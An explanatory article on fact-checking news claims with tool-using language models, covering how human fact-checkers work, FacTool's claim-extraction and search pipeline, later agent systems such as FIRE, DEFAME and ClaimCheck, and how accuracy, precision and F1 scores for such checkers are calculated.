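# Fact-checking news with tool-using language models: FacTool, later systems and how accurate they are

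## What checking a news claim involves

Fact-checking means finding out whether a public statement is true and publishing the answer with the evidence for it. Newspapers and magazines have long checked their own articles before printing them. Independent organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes in the United States and Full Fact in Britain check what politicians say and what circulates online. In June 2026 the Duke Reporters' Lab, which has tracked the field since 2014, counted 437 active fact-checking projects, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 (Ryan, *2026 census*, 2026).

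Since 2023, researchers have built programs that try to check news claims using a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that responds to written instructions with text. FacTool, an early example from that year, splits a text into separate claims, searches for evidence on each and gives each one a verdict. A simpler method is to ask the model directly whether a claim is true. Searching takes time and money and can introduce errors, so it is worthwhile only if it makes the verdicts more accurate. It may improve accuracy more for some kinds of claims than for others.

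### The fact-checker's job

Micallef, Armacost and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 fact-checkers from 19 countries for *True or False*, and all of them described much the same routine. They pick a claim, put it in context, consult data and experts, write up the result and get it to readers. One interviewee, in Kazakhstan, described checking a claim that a Canadian think tank had ranked Hong Kong's police the sixth most reliable force in the world in 2019. He first had to find out whether the think tank existed, and whether it was really a think tank or just a firm registered in Canada. Only then could he look for the study and check how many countries it covered and what criteria it used.

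Choosing a claim takes effort because there are far too many to check. An Argentine fact-checker in the same study mentioned 300 reader requests a day. Fact-checkers exclude opinions and claims on which nobody could obtain data. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) lists the questions that PolitiFact's staff ask about the rest, including whether the statement is significant, whether people are likely to repeat it, and whether an ordinary listener would wonder if it is true.

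The fact-checker then gathers evidence, which the ten professionals interviewed by Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein for *Show Me the Work* (2025) treated as the core of the task. They wanted primary sources, such as court documents, official statements, raw statistics and the person who first made the claim. A Ukrainian journalist avoided citing news articles because the media add their own interpretation. When no document settled the matter, the fact-checkers contacted officials or academics who could. *Show Me the Work* notes that automated systems mostly rely on secondary sources such as Wikipedia, news reports and existing fact-checks, and that they tend to assess each document separately, whereas a person compares the sources.

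One person seldom decides the verdict. At PolitiFact, the writer recommends a rating and three editors decide it. Louis Jacobson, the site's chief correspondent, told iMEdD, a Greek journalism organisation, in 2026 that the editors usually reach consensus without a vote. Under two of the rules Adair sets out, the speaker carries the burden of proof, and the editors judge a statement by the information available when the speaker made it. Both rules matter for any program that tries to reproduce the site's verdicts. Besides the verdict, a published fact-check usually gives background, traces where the claim came from, clarifies what the claim could mean and addresses counter-arguments, according to *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025).

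### Verdicts in shades

Most misleading claims are neither plainly true nor plainly false, so many organisations grade them. PolitiFact uses a six-point scale, the Truth-O-Meter.

| Rating | What it means |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing important missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but in need of clarification or further information |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but short of important details or out of context |
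| Mostly False | Some truth in it, but silent on critical facts that would change the impression |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous as well |

(The fourth rating was "Barely True" until July 2011. Readers had complained that the name put too much weight on "true", as Adair explains in *A change in the meter* (2011).)

PolitiFact's *Latest Half-True Fact-checks* includes Donald Trump's statement, in March 2026, that more Americans were working than ever before. The number of people at work tends to set records because the population grows, so a real record can still give a false picture of the labour market. A program that can only answer "true" or "false" has no suitable label for such a claim.

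Some fact-checkers also criticise graded labels. A Polish director told Warren and colleagues that such labels make reality look much simpler than it is. Some organisations, including Full Fact, instead write a verdict of a sentence or more. FactCheck.org doesn't use a graded label either, according to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025).

Nearly every test of an automated checker treats published human verdicts as the right answers, so it matters whether human fact-checkers agree with each other. They broadly do. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) compares Snopes with PolitiFact and reports one conflicting verdict among 749 matching claims, after adjusting for minor differences in rating. This is good evidence that the two organisations rarely contradict each other but, because of the adjustment, much weaker evidence that they would distinguish Half True from Mostly False in the same way.

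### How long it takes, and the wish to automate it

A fact-checker in Kyrgyzstan told Micallef and colleagues that the easiest checks take an hour, most take two or three days, and a very difficult one can take a month or more. Much of that time is spent waiting. Government reports may not be online, press offices can need days to explain their own statistics, and experts are busy. Software can speed up searching and reading, but it does little to help when an official doesn't call back. Rushing also has risks. Fact-checkers interviewed for *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023) said that pressure to produce a result can lead people to cut corners.

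The organisations doing this work are small and getting poorer. Of the 141 that answered the survey for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38.3% had cut staff during 2025. More than half (53.3%) had built AI tools into their work, most often for research. Over the next three years, 73% expected AI to play a supporting role, and only 5.8% expected it to take the lead.

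Attempts to automate fact-checking are older than today's chatbots. In 2014 Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel proposed treating it as a chain of computing tasks (identify claims, find evidence, produce verdicts), according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021). ClaimBuster, which a team at the University of Texas at Arlington presented in 2017, is best known for the first step, picking out the sentences in a debate or speech that deserve checking. Some of the professional fact-checkers whom Micallef and colleagues interviewed used it to see whether a claim was checkable. FEVER, a dataset from 2018, gave researchers a common test for the later steps. It used claims written for the purpose and treated Wikipedia as the trusted source. A system had to decide whether Wikipedia supported a claim, refuted it or held too little information.

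From 2023, developers could give several of these steps to one LLM. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a design shared by FacTool and two other systems of the time, FactScore and Factcheck-GPT. These systems break a document into atomic claims, each a short statement of one fact that can be true or false by itself, and then verify the claims one by one against Wikipedia or the web. The paper discusses all three as ways of measuring errors in text written by LLMs, so using them to check news goes beyond the use it discusses.

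### What a language model has to go on

An LLM learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. In the process, its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, come to hold a great deal of information about the world, but not as a list of facts with sources. A model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot trained before 2019, which may contain nothing about COVID-19 and can still produce confident, wrong answers about it. Newer models have later cutoffs, but their training data never include this morning's news.

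Take an invented claim: "The town council voted last night to close the library." There are several ways to put it to a model.

With plain prompting, the user asks the model for a verdict and supplies no outside evidence. Because the vote took place after the model's cutoff, the model can only either guess from what councils generally do or decline to give a verdict for lack of information, which is called abstaining.

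With tool use, the model can call an outside program, here usually a web search engine. The model writes a query, and the search engine returns results as text, which the model reads before it answers. The search may find the council's minutes, a local paper's report, or nothing.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means finding relevant documents and putting them in the prompt before the model answers. The documents can come from the live web, in which case RAG and tool use overlap, or from a fixed archive. The model need not help choose them. An archive of Wikipedia articles would not help check the claim about the library.

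None of this changes the model's parameters. What changes is the text in front of it, and with that text come new ways to be wrong: the search may return the wrong town's council, or a page that is itself mistaken. Guo and colleagues observe that most automated systems simply assume a trustworthy source, so that "true" comes to mean "consistent with what the search found". They prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" for that reason. (Search can also flatter a system in a test, if it turns up a published fact-check of the very claim in question.)

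### Why news is harder than an encyclopedia

There is usually much less evidence for checking a news claim than for checking a claim about the capital of France, on which thousands of documents agree, all old enough to be in the training data. Early reports of an event conflict, and later ones revise them, so the right verdict can depend on when the claim is checked. PolitiFact's rule about timing deals with this for human editors, but a program that searches months later will find pages that did not exist when the claim was made.

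Local matters are poorly documented. Micallef and colleagues heard that in less developed regions the necessary data are often not online. A program also may not find earlier work by a professional fact-checker on a local politician. Poynter, a journalism institute, has reported that even in the United States, politicians in 29 states get little scrutiny for what they say.

A claim can mislead even when every word is accurate. An Indian fact-checker told Micallef and colleagues about cases where the numbers are right but the speaker leaves out the context, which he also counted as misinformation. Even when a number is wrong, correcting it may be the smaller part of the job. Guo and colleagues reproduce a PolitiFact check of Trump's statement in a 2020 debate that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had brought back none. Checking the first half takes only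 one statistic, the gain before the pandemic, which was about 450,000. The second half depends on the month the count starts from, and a person or system has to choose that month even if a search engine can return the monthly figures. Obama and Biden gained 916,000 jobs counting from the start of the recovery after the Great Recession, and PolitiFact had to argue that this was the fair starting point.

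### How to score a checker

Suppose that a program checks 100 invented claims, of which 80 are true and 20 false.

| | Program's verdict: true | Program's verdict: false | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 70 | 6 | 4 | 80 |
| False claims | 4 | 12 | 4 | 20 |

Accuracy is the share of claims with the right verdict, here 70 + 12 out of 100, or 82%. That figure counts the eight abstentions as errors. Excluding them raises accuracy to 82 out of 92, or 89%, without changing any verdict. A program can therefore look more accurate by abstaining on hard claims, and two published accuracies are comparable only if abstentions are counted the same way in both.

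For a reader who wants to catch falsehoods, other measures are more useful. The program gave the verdict "false" 18 times and was right in 12 of them, so its precision on false claims is 67%. It found 12 of the 20 false claims that were there, so its recall is 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score for the verdict "false" is therefore 0.63. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a program with very low recall cannot score well even if its precision is perfect. The same calculation for the verdict "true" gives 0.91. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, 0.77 here, and it gives the 20 false claims as much weight as the 80 true ones.

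A one-line program that labels every claim true would have an accuracy of 80% on the same claims, two points below the real checker, without catching a single falsehood. Its F1 for "true" would be 0.89. Only its F1 for "false", which would be zero, and its macro F1, which would be 0.44, would show that it cannot detect false claims.

The share of false items varies widely between test sets, so a system can score well on some of them by giving the same answer every time. Wang and colleagues list the error rates that human annotators found in several collections, including 12.3% in HaluEval and 68% in FreshQA. Marking every item true would score about 88% on HaluEval and 32% on FreshQA. Political fact-checks lean toward false claims because journalists look for dubious statements. According to iMEdD, about three-quarters of the Trump claims that PolitiFact has checked fall in the bottom three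 ratings, so always answering "false" would score well on them.

With six ratings, some wrong answers are closer to the right one than others, but ordinary accuracy and macro F1 treat them all the same. A program that answers Mostly True when PolitiFact's editors chose True loses as much as one that answers Pants on Fire.

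## How FacTool and later systems reach a verdict

FacTool checks a text in a fixed series of steps, or pipeline, and most later systems keep that outline but change a few of the steps. Chern, Chern and colleagues (*FACTOOL*, 2023) designed it to catch factual errors in the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT. A news report can go through the same steps, since FacTool needs only a piece of text to start from and the sample texts in its instructions read like short news items.

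### FacTool's five steps

FacTool begins by extracting a list of atomic claims from the text. Chern and colleagues used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) for this, without training a special model. They gave it a plain-English definition of a claim and two sample texts. Each claim should describe one fact in no more than 15 words, with names in place of pronouns, so that it makes sense on its own. One sample, a three-sentence report about the tennis player Tomas Berdych, becomes seven claims. Its sentence about the sixth seed reaching the Monte Carlo Masters final for the first time supplies three of them: Berdych is the sixth seed, he reaches the final, and he reaches it for the first time.

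ChatGPT or GPT-4 then writes two search queries for each claim. The sample queries in the prompt mostly pair a question with a few keywords. For the false claim that Bill Gates is the CEO of Twitter, they are "Who is the CEO of twitter?" and "CEO Twitter". Leaving out Gates's name is sensible, because a query that repeats an error can favour pages that happen to contain the same words.

In the tool querying step, FacTool sends the queries to Google through Serper, a commercial service that returns Google's results in a form a program can read. The evidence collection step then keeps the snippets, the few lines of text that Google shows with each link, along with any answer boxes and fact panels. FacTool does not open the linked pages, which makes it faster and cheaper, but a crucial sentence halfway down an article reaches the model only if Google includes it in the snippet.

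In the last step, agreement verification, the model receives the claim and the snippets, reasons step by step, and labels the claim true or false. If it finds an error, it also describes and corrects it. The prompt includes a warning that pieces of evidence may contradict each other and a requirement for more than one piece before the model labels a claim false.

The model has no label for "not enough evidence", so it must choose true or false even if the search found nothing useful. The prompt also makes consulting the evidence optional ("if needed"). When the snippets don't help, the verdict can come from the model's memory, and a reader can't tell this from the label.

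A system can have good evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. With ChatGPT as the judge, FacTool labelled the claim that Sonia Sotomayor is a female US Supreme Court justice as false, on the grounds that the claim did not mention that she was the first Latina on the court.

A sample run on GAIR-NLP's *FacTool* page, from which users can install the program, shows how untidy the evidence can be. The program checks the text "Graham Neubig is a professor at MIT". (Neubig, one of FacTool's authors, works at Carnegie Mellon University.) It searches for "Graham Neubig current position" and "Is Graham Neubig a professor at MIT?" and gets back ten pieces of evidence. Three give his job at Carnegie Mellon and two describe his research. Four are notes from Google's results page that a search word was missing from a result. The other, probably returned because the second query contained "MIT",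 is a fragment from YouTube in which "MIT Embodied Intelligence" appears near the name of a speaker called Graham. GPT-4 relied on the Carnegie Mellon snippets, called the claim false and corrected the employer.

FacTool also checks code, arithmetic and citations, using other tools instead of Google. For code, the model writes three test inputs and three solutions. FacTool runs the solutions, treats the majority output for each input as correct, and passes the original code only if its outputs match. For arithmetic, the model extracts each calculation, such as 30/3 = 10, and turns it into a line of Python that prints True or False. For citations, FacTool looks up the title in Google Scholar, requires an exact match on title and year, and has the model judge whether the authors match. Good results on arithmetic are weak evidence about news, because the Python output is practically the verdict,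 while someone still has to interpret the text a news search returns.

### One sentence, step by step

The sentence "Sabalenka beat Zheng 6-3, 6-2 to win the 2024 Australian Open final at Rod Laver Arena on January 20" is correct except for the date, which should be January 27. The claims and queries below are illustrations that follow FacTool's instructions, not the program's output.

| Atomic claim | Search queries | Evidence needed | Correct verdict |
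|---|---|---|---|
| Sabalenka beat Zheng in the 2024 Australian Open final. | "Who played in the 2024 Australian Open women's final?"; "Sabalenka Zheng final" | A report with both finalists and the result | True |
| Sabalenka won the 2024 Australian Open. | "Who won the 2024 Australian Open women's singles?"; "Australian Open 2024 champion" | A report or a list of champions | True |
| Sabalenka won the 2024 Australian Open final 6-3, 6-2. | "What was the score of the 2024 Australian Open women's final?"; "Sabalenka Zheng score" | The score of this match, not of another between the same players | True |
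| Sabalenka and Zheng played the 2024 Australian Open final at Rod Laver Arena. | "Where was the 2024 Australian Open women's final?"; "Australian Open final venue" | The venue of the women's final | True |
| Sabalenka and Zheng played the 2024 Australian Open final on January 20. | "When was the 2024 Australian Open women's final?"; "Sabalenka Zheng final date" | The calendar date of the final | False |

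One good source is enough to check all five claims. *Australian Open 2024* (2024), a match report on the Olympics website, states in one sentence that Sabalenka won 6-3, 6-2 in Rod Laver Arena on Saturday night, 27 January. If Google returned that sentence as a snippet, the model would have to do little more than compare the claims with it.

Other pages about the same match are less helpful. The opening sentence of AP's *Aryna Sabalenka beats Zheng Qinwen* (2024) gives the winner, the loser and the score, but it gives the date only as "on Saturday", and January 20, 2024 was also a Saturday. The publication date at the top of the story would show which Saturday was meant, but a snippet doesn't always include it. Given only the opening sentence, the model could reasonably conclude that the evidence fits the claim.

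Xinhua's *Rod Laver Arena erupts for historic all-Chinese derby* (2024) reports that Zheng also played at Rod Laver Arena on January 20, beating Wang Yafan in the third round. A query with the wrong date, such as "Zheng Rod Laver Arena January 20", is likely to bring up this match. The snippet could then show the player, tournament, arena and date together, and a careless reader would take it as support for the false claim.

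Sources can also disagree. *Aryna Sabalenka def. Qinwen Zheng 6-3, 6-2*, a page on a fantasy-tennis site, dates the final to January 26 instead of January 27. Both dates rule out January 20, so a program using this page could correctly call the claim false but still give the reader a wrong date as the correction.

### From claims to a whole text

Chern and colleagues count a whole answer as false if any of its claims is false, so the Sabalenka sentence counts as false. FacTool also reports the share of claims that are true, which here is 80%. GAIR-NLP's page gives an arithmetic example in which a chatbot calculates a 25% delivery fee correctly but gets the bill's total wrong by $1,000. One of the two calculations is right, so that share is 0.5 and the whole answer counts as false.

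That suits arithmetic, where one wrong step usually ruins the result, better than it suits news. If the sentence had given the right date and the wrong score, it would have received the same two results, "false" and 80%. Neither result depends on how much the error matters to a reader, which PolitiFact tries to capture with its middle ratings.

The rule also makes the verdict on a text depend on many separate judgements. Suppose that each one is right 90% of the time and that mistakes on one claim have nothing to do with mistakes on another. The chance that all five are right is then

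0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

or 59%. Longer texts do worse, and a small gain in reliability per claim makes a large difference:

| Claims in the text | All right, at 90% per claim | At 95% per claim | At 99% per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |

These mistakes affect verdicts on true texts more than on false ones. At 90% accuracy per claim, a program would wrongly reject an accurate five-claim text 41% of the time, because a single false alarm is enough. It would reject the Sabalenka sentence 93% of the time, though in about three runs out of a hundred it would do so for the wrong reason, having accepted the false date and rejected something true. So a checker that follows this rule looks good at catching false texts, but it also becomes more likely to reject accurate texts as they get longer.

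Real mistakes are rarely independent, because the same model judges all five claims, often from the same few snippets, and so tends to get several wrong together. If mistakes always came together, all five verdicts would be right 90% of the time, so a real system probably falls between 59% and 90%. The calculation also leaves out claims that the extraction step misses, which the system never checks.

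### Choosing and rewording the claims

The extraction step can also fail less obviously, by producing a claim that is ambiguous without the original text. A tennis fan in January 2024 would know who "Zheng" is, but Zheng Jie also played at the Australian Open, in 2010 and 2013. "The 2024 Australian Open final" could also mean the men's final. Rewriting a claim so that it can be understood without the original text is called decontextualisation, and FacTool does a limited version of it when it replaces pronouns.

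*Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) divides fact-checking into eight steps: split the text into claims, reword each claim so it can be understood on its own, pick out those worth checking, collect evidence, determine how each piece of evidence bears on the claim, decide whether the claim needs correction, correct it, and rewrite the text. Wang and colleagues, who also released the framework under the name Factcheck-GPT, separated the steps so that they could find where a system fails, which they could not do by testing only its final verdicts.

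One of their examples shows why replacing pronouns isn't always enough. A text about Canada adds that Queen Elizabeth II is "also" the queen of 15 other Commonwealth realms. Without the sentence before it, the word "other" has nothing to refer to. The claim has to be rewritten as either "Queen Elizabeth II is queen of 16 Commonwealth realms, including Canada" or "Queen Elizabeth II is queen of 15 Commonwealth realms besides Canada."

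Selecting check-worthy claims removes opinions, questions and remarks such as a chatbot's comments about itself, and it can also remove common knowledge. This step saved almost no work on the chatbot answers that Wang and colleagues studied, where 661 of 678 claims were worth checking. A political speech or an opinion column would presumably contain far more that a checker should skip. Wang and colleagues also graded claims by importance, which partly answers the objection that a wrong date counts as much as a wrong winner.

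Factcheck-Bench has finer labels for evidence too. A snippet can support a claim, support part of it, refute it or be irrelevant. For the claim that Elon Musk is the founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX, a source that only calls him its CEO gives partial support. Similarly, AP's "on Saturday" supports part of the claim about the date of the final. When the evidence is missing or too contradictory to resolve, the verdict can be "not enough evidence", the option that FacTool lacks. Wang and colleagues call the problem of combining sources that disagree "an open question". In practice, they considered how reliable each source was and looked for more sources.

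An automatic search gave human annotators five pieces of evidence for each of 661 check-worthy claims. For 222 of the claims, about a third, the annotators could not reach a verdict from that evidence and had to search by hand. A fixed pipeline like FacTool's cannot search again when its first results are not enough, because it writes both queries before it has seen any results.

### Letting the model search again

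*ReAct*, short for reasoning and acting, is a general method that lets a language model try different search words when its first search fails. The model writes a short piece of reasoning, takes an action, reads the result, and reasons again. In *ReAct* (2022), the actions are simple operations on Wikipedia. A search returns the first five sentences of an article, or a list of similar titles if no such article exists. A lookup finds the next sentence that contains a given word, like Ctrl+F in a browser. One task was to verify claims from FEVER, the Wikipedia-based dataset. A model that decides after each result whether to search again or to answer is called an agent.

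Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, adapted this method to claims that journalists had checked. Their agent, which ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, gets the whole claim, with the speaker and date, and doesn't split it into atomic claims. It can search Google up to three times and sees ten result previews each time. After the third search it must answer with one of PolitiFact's six ratings or "uncertain". Quelle and Bovet removed fact-checkers' pages from the results so the agent could not copy the published verdict.

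In one example, a viral image from March 2020 included the claim that Bernie Sanders "only had 3,444 votes" in Nevada. The agent searched for "Bernie Sanders Nevada 2020 votes count". The results included a *Washington Post* preview with Sanders at 6,788 and 46.8, ahead of Joe Biden at 2,927 and 20.2. These figures don't clearly refute the claim, because the preview gives no units and a caucus produces counts of delegates as well as votes. An agent can search again to find out which count this is, but whether it does depends on whether the model detects the ambiguity.

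Quelle and Bovet also tried giving the agent whole web pages, but these were too long for the models to take in at once. When they used a standard ranking formula to select the most relevant parts of each page, the verdicts were no better than with Google's previews. Models now accept much longer inputs than they did in 2023, so page length is mostly no longer a problem.

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024 for long chatbot answers, also writes its queries one at a time, basing each on earlier results. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) write in *FIRE* that SAFE makes a fixed number of searches before giving a verdict, however difficult the claim is. This wastes searches on easy claims and may not provide enough for hard ones.

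FIRE combines the decision to search with the verdict itself. Xie and colleagues write it as a function of the claim *c*, the evidence so far *E*, and the model's own knowledge *k*:

f(c, E, k) = a final answer, if the model is confident; otherwise a new search query

Each search adds its results to *E*, and the model decides again. When it reaches a set limit, it has to answer with what it has. The model can also give a verdict without searching, while *E* is still empty, and most of the savings come from these cases. Xie and colleagues estimate that checking one atomic claim the usual way costs about two cents, even with cheap services, which adds up quickly over long texts. They report that FIRE cut the cost of running the model by a factor of 7.6 and the cost of searching by a factor of 16.5.

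In early trials by Xie and colleagues, models tended to send nearly the same query repeatedly, even when told to look for something new. The researchers tried stopping the loop when consecutive queries or results were very similar, and prompting the model for more variety. Models were also sometimes too confident, so another variant required at least one or two searches before any verdict.

For news, the option to skip the search is the riskiest part of the design. A model whose training data cover January 2024 may well be able to check a claim about the Sabalenka final without searching. Its training data can't include last night's council vote, so the design works only if the model detects that it needs to search. Xie and colleagues tested FIRE on claims from collections of chatbot answers about general knowledge, so the savings they measured don't show how it would perform on fresh news.

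Agents may also stop too soon after one search. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested a similar agent that could request a second round of evidence. It did so for 16 of 63 claims (25%) from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, and for 17 of 55 (31%) from ClimateCheck. These low shares could mean that one search was usually enough or that the agent stopped too soon. Human annotators in Factcheck-Bench asked for more evidence about as often.

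### Planning the search and writing a report

Text search cannot tell whether a photograph of a flooded street shows this week's storm or one from ten years ago. About 80% of the claims that professional fact-checkers examine include an image or other media, according to research that Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2024), in *DEFAME*, cite as a reason for their design. DEFAME accepts images as well as text, and it begins with a plan. The model looks at the claim and chooses among four tools:

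- web search
- image search, which finds pictures from a description
- reverse image search, which finds other pages that carry the same picture
- geolocation, which estimates the countries where a picture could come from

A reverse image search could find the flood photograph in an article from years earlier, evidence that reasoning about the caption could not provide.

After planning, DEFAME runs the tools, summarises the results and reasons step by step about what they imply for the claim. It then chooses a verdict and writes a justification with links. If the verdict is "not enough information", it returns to planning, for up to three rounds in total. Unlike FacTool, DEFAME opens and reads the web pages it finds, but only the top three for each query.

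Each stage adds to a single document, the fact-checking report, and the model receives the current version every time it is called. This lets the planner avoid repeating an action or pursuing a dead end. People can read the full record, which can be very long, or a short summary at the end. One weakness is that later stages mostly work from summaries of the pages. If a summary drops the words "third round" from the Xinhua article about Zheng, the model may not detect the omission.

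Braun and colleagues also blocked major fact-checking sites and, when they knew a claim's date, any page published after it. This keeps a test fair, and the date limit resembles PolitiFact's rule about timing. But for someone checking an old claim today, later pages may be the best evidence.

In *ClaimCheck*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) borrowed much of this design for text claims and asked whether it could run on a much smaller model. Large commercial models are expensive, and outsiders cannot inspect them. ClaimCheck uses Qwen3-4B, a freely available model small enough to run on a good home computer. The system plans queries, fetches the top three results for each and summarises the useful ones. It then combines the summaries into one analysis. If it decides something is still missing, it writes another query and searches again. Finally, it gives a verdict and an explanation. The user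 can follow the process on a web page and download the report.

ClaimCheck has no separate step for splitting a claim into atomic claims. Its planning instructions only tell the model to consider different aspects of the claim, but Putta and colleagues observed that Qwen3 often broke the claim down in its reasoning anyway. A check took an average of 66 seconds on a data-centre chip and 79 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

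### A verdict for each source, and a stated confidence

Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) objected in *FACTS & EVIDENCE* that most checkers give the user one label and little way to question it. Their tool splits a text into atomic claims and searches the web for each, as FacTool does, but judges each claim separately against every source. It shows the user whether each source supports the claim, doesn't support it or is irrelevant, gives a written reason, and tags the type of source, such as news, blog, social media or government website.

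A sentence's credibility score is the fraction of the pieces of evidence that support its claims. The tool shows sentences in green if they score at least 0.6, in red if they score below 0.3, and in orange otherwise. Users can remove a single page or a whole type of source with checkboxes, and the tool then recalculates the score. Someone checking a medical text might exclude blogs and social media. For the tennis sentence, a user could remove the fantasy-tennis page with the wrong date, but they could just as easily remove every source they disagree with.

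Such an average can also hide a false claim, which is the opposite fault to that of FacTool's strict rule. Suppose the tool finds three sources for each of the five Sabalenka claims, and the sources support the four true claims but not the date. Twelve of the 15 pieces of evidence then support the claims, so the score is 0.8 and the sentence appears in green despite the wrong date. The user would have to open the list of claims to find the error. Boonsanong and colleagues also give every piece of evidence equal weight, so three websites that reprint one agency story count three times.

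*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that systems are forced to give a verdict. Evidence Chain Evaluation is an agent that runs on GPT-5.4, a much newer model than those in the other systems. It has four tools: a web search, two search engines for academic papers, and a program that executes code. The agent is advised to start with a web search, add the academic searches for claims about research, and prefer code for anything it can calculate. Within these guidelines, it chooses which tools to use over up to eight rounds.

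Its answer has several parts. The verdict is "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain". With it come a confidence score between 0 and 1, a short explanation, and a source level:

| Level | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| L1 | Code execution or another direct check |
| L2 | Scholarly papers |
| L3 | Books and official documents |
| L4 | News reports, forum posts and other web pages |
| L5 | Nothing from outside, only what the model already knows |

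L5 is a useful addition because it marks verdicts based on the model's memory, which FacTool leaves unmarked. But the scale is too coarse for news. An AP report and an anonymous forum post both belong to L4, and telling such sources apart is a large part of a journalist's work. The scale fits better in the fields Yang's test claims came from, such as science, history and medicine.

The model itself judges whether it has enough evidence or should return "uncertain", and it assigns its own confidence score and source level. No formula derives the verdict from the evidence. Yang notes that earlier research found a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy only imperfectly, so verdicts with a score of 0.9 won't necessarily be right nine times out of ten.

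### Search inside the chatbot

Most people who check a claim with AI today ask a chatbot with built-in web search instead of using one of these programs. The model can write queries, read results, search again and weigh what it finds, but the user does not see these steps as separate modules with a record of what each one produced. Developers also cannot easily replace a single step, which Boonsanong and colleagues could do when they compared ways of selecting passages.

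Putta and colleagues compared ClaimCheck with GPT-4o using OpenAI's built-in search tool. GPT-4o took about one second per claim, compared with roughly a minute for ClaimCheck. However, they could not restrict OpenAI's tool to pages from before a given date, and it often retrieved the published fact-checks from which the test claims came. This answer leakage inflates test scores, but it doesn't harm a user who wants to know whether an old claim is true.

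A chatbot may show links beside its answer, but it usually doesn't list the atomic claims, give a verdict on each or record the snippets it set aside. If it wrongly accepted January 20 as the date of the Sabalenka final, a user could not easily tell whether it had skipped the search, found a page about Zheng's third-round match instead, or misunderstood the right page.

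## Tests of FacTool by its developers and by others

Chern and colleagues tested FacTool in 2023 on ChatGPT's answers to 50 general-knowledge questions. The questions came from sources such as the question-and-answer website Quora and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. ChatGPT split the answers into 233 claims, and the researchers labelled these by hand, 177 as true and 56 as false. A program that called every claim true would have been right 76% of the time.

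FacTool's developers compared it with asking the same model to find errors in a claim without tools, a method they called "self-check". One version of the self-check prompt included three worked examples and the other had none. They ran both methods on the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced.

### What searching changed

With GPT-4, FacTool gave the right verdict on 84.12% of the claims, compared with 79.83% for the better of the two self-checks. With ChatGPT, it was right on 74.25%, compared with 75.54% for the better self-check. By accuracy alone, search helped GPT-4 a little but left ChatGPT slightly worse than a program that always answers "true".

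The published precision and recall give a fuller picture, because they are enough to rebuild the counts. FacTool with GPT-4 had a recall of 85.31% on true claims, which means that it accepted 151 of the 177. Its precision was 93.21%, so those 151 made up 93.21% of everything it accepted, or 162 claims. The other 11 were false claims that it let through. It therefore caught 45 of the 56 false claims and wrongly rejected 26 true ones. The same arithmetic works for the other methods:

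| Model and method | False claims caught (of 56) | True claims rejected (of 177) | Accuracy | F1 for "true" | F1 for "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, FacTool | 45 | 26 | 84% | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4, self-check with three examples | 34 | 25 | 80% | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| ChatGPT, FacTool | 43 | 47 | 74% | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| ChatGPT, self-check with no examples | 16 | 17 | 76% | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Always "true" | 0 | 0 | 76% | 0.86 | 0 |

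With GPT-4, search caught 11 more false claims and rejected only one more true one, a clear improvement. With ChatGPT, it caught 27 more false claims but rejected 30 more true ones. An editor checking a draft before publication might welcome that change, but a website that puts public warning labels on posts probably would not.

Chern and colleagues reported F1 with "true" as the positive class, which obscures the trade-off between catching false claims and accepting true ones. The formula counts true claims accepted, true claims rejected and false claims accepted. It leaves out false claims caught, so catching one raises the score only by removing an error. With three true claims for every false one, the score mostly rewards answering "true". ChatGPT's self-check scores higher than FacTool on this measure, and a program that always answers "true" scores higher than both. With "false" as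 the positive class, FacTool scores 0.59 and the self-check 0.36.

The GPT-4 result is encouraging but rests on a small sample. The gain in accuracy is ten claims, 196 right against 186. For 233 claims, an accuracy of 84% has a margin of error of about five points either way, and the true margin is wider because claims from the same answer aren't independent. Running both methods on the same claims makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this margin implies. Newer work has the same problem. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a searching agent finished four and six points ahead of a simpler single-pass system on two sets of claims and five points behind on a third, but the sample was too small to rule out chance for any of these differences.

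Of the 50 answers, 23 were entirely accurate and 27 contained at least one false claim. FacTool with GPT-4 judged 78% of the whole answers correctly, against 64% for the better self-check. It caught 25 of the 27 flawed answers but rejected 9 of the 23 accurate ones (39%). It had rejected only 15% of true claims, but the rate is higher for whole answers because FacTool rejects an answer if it rejects any claim in it.

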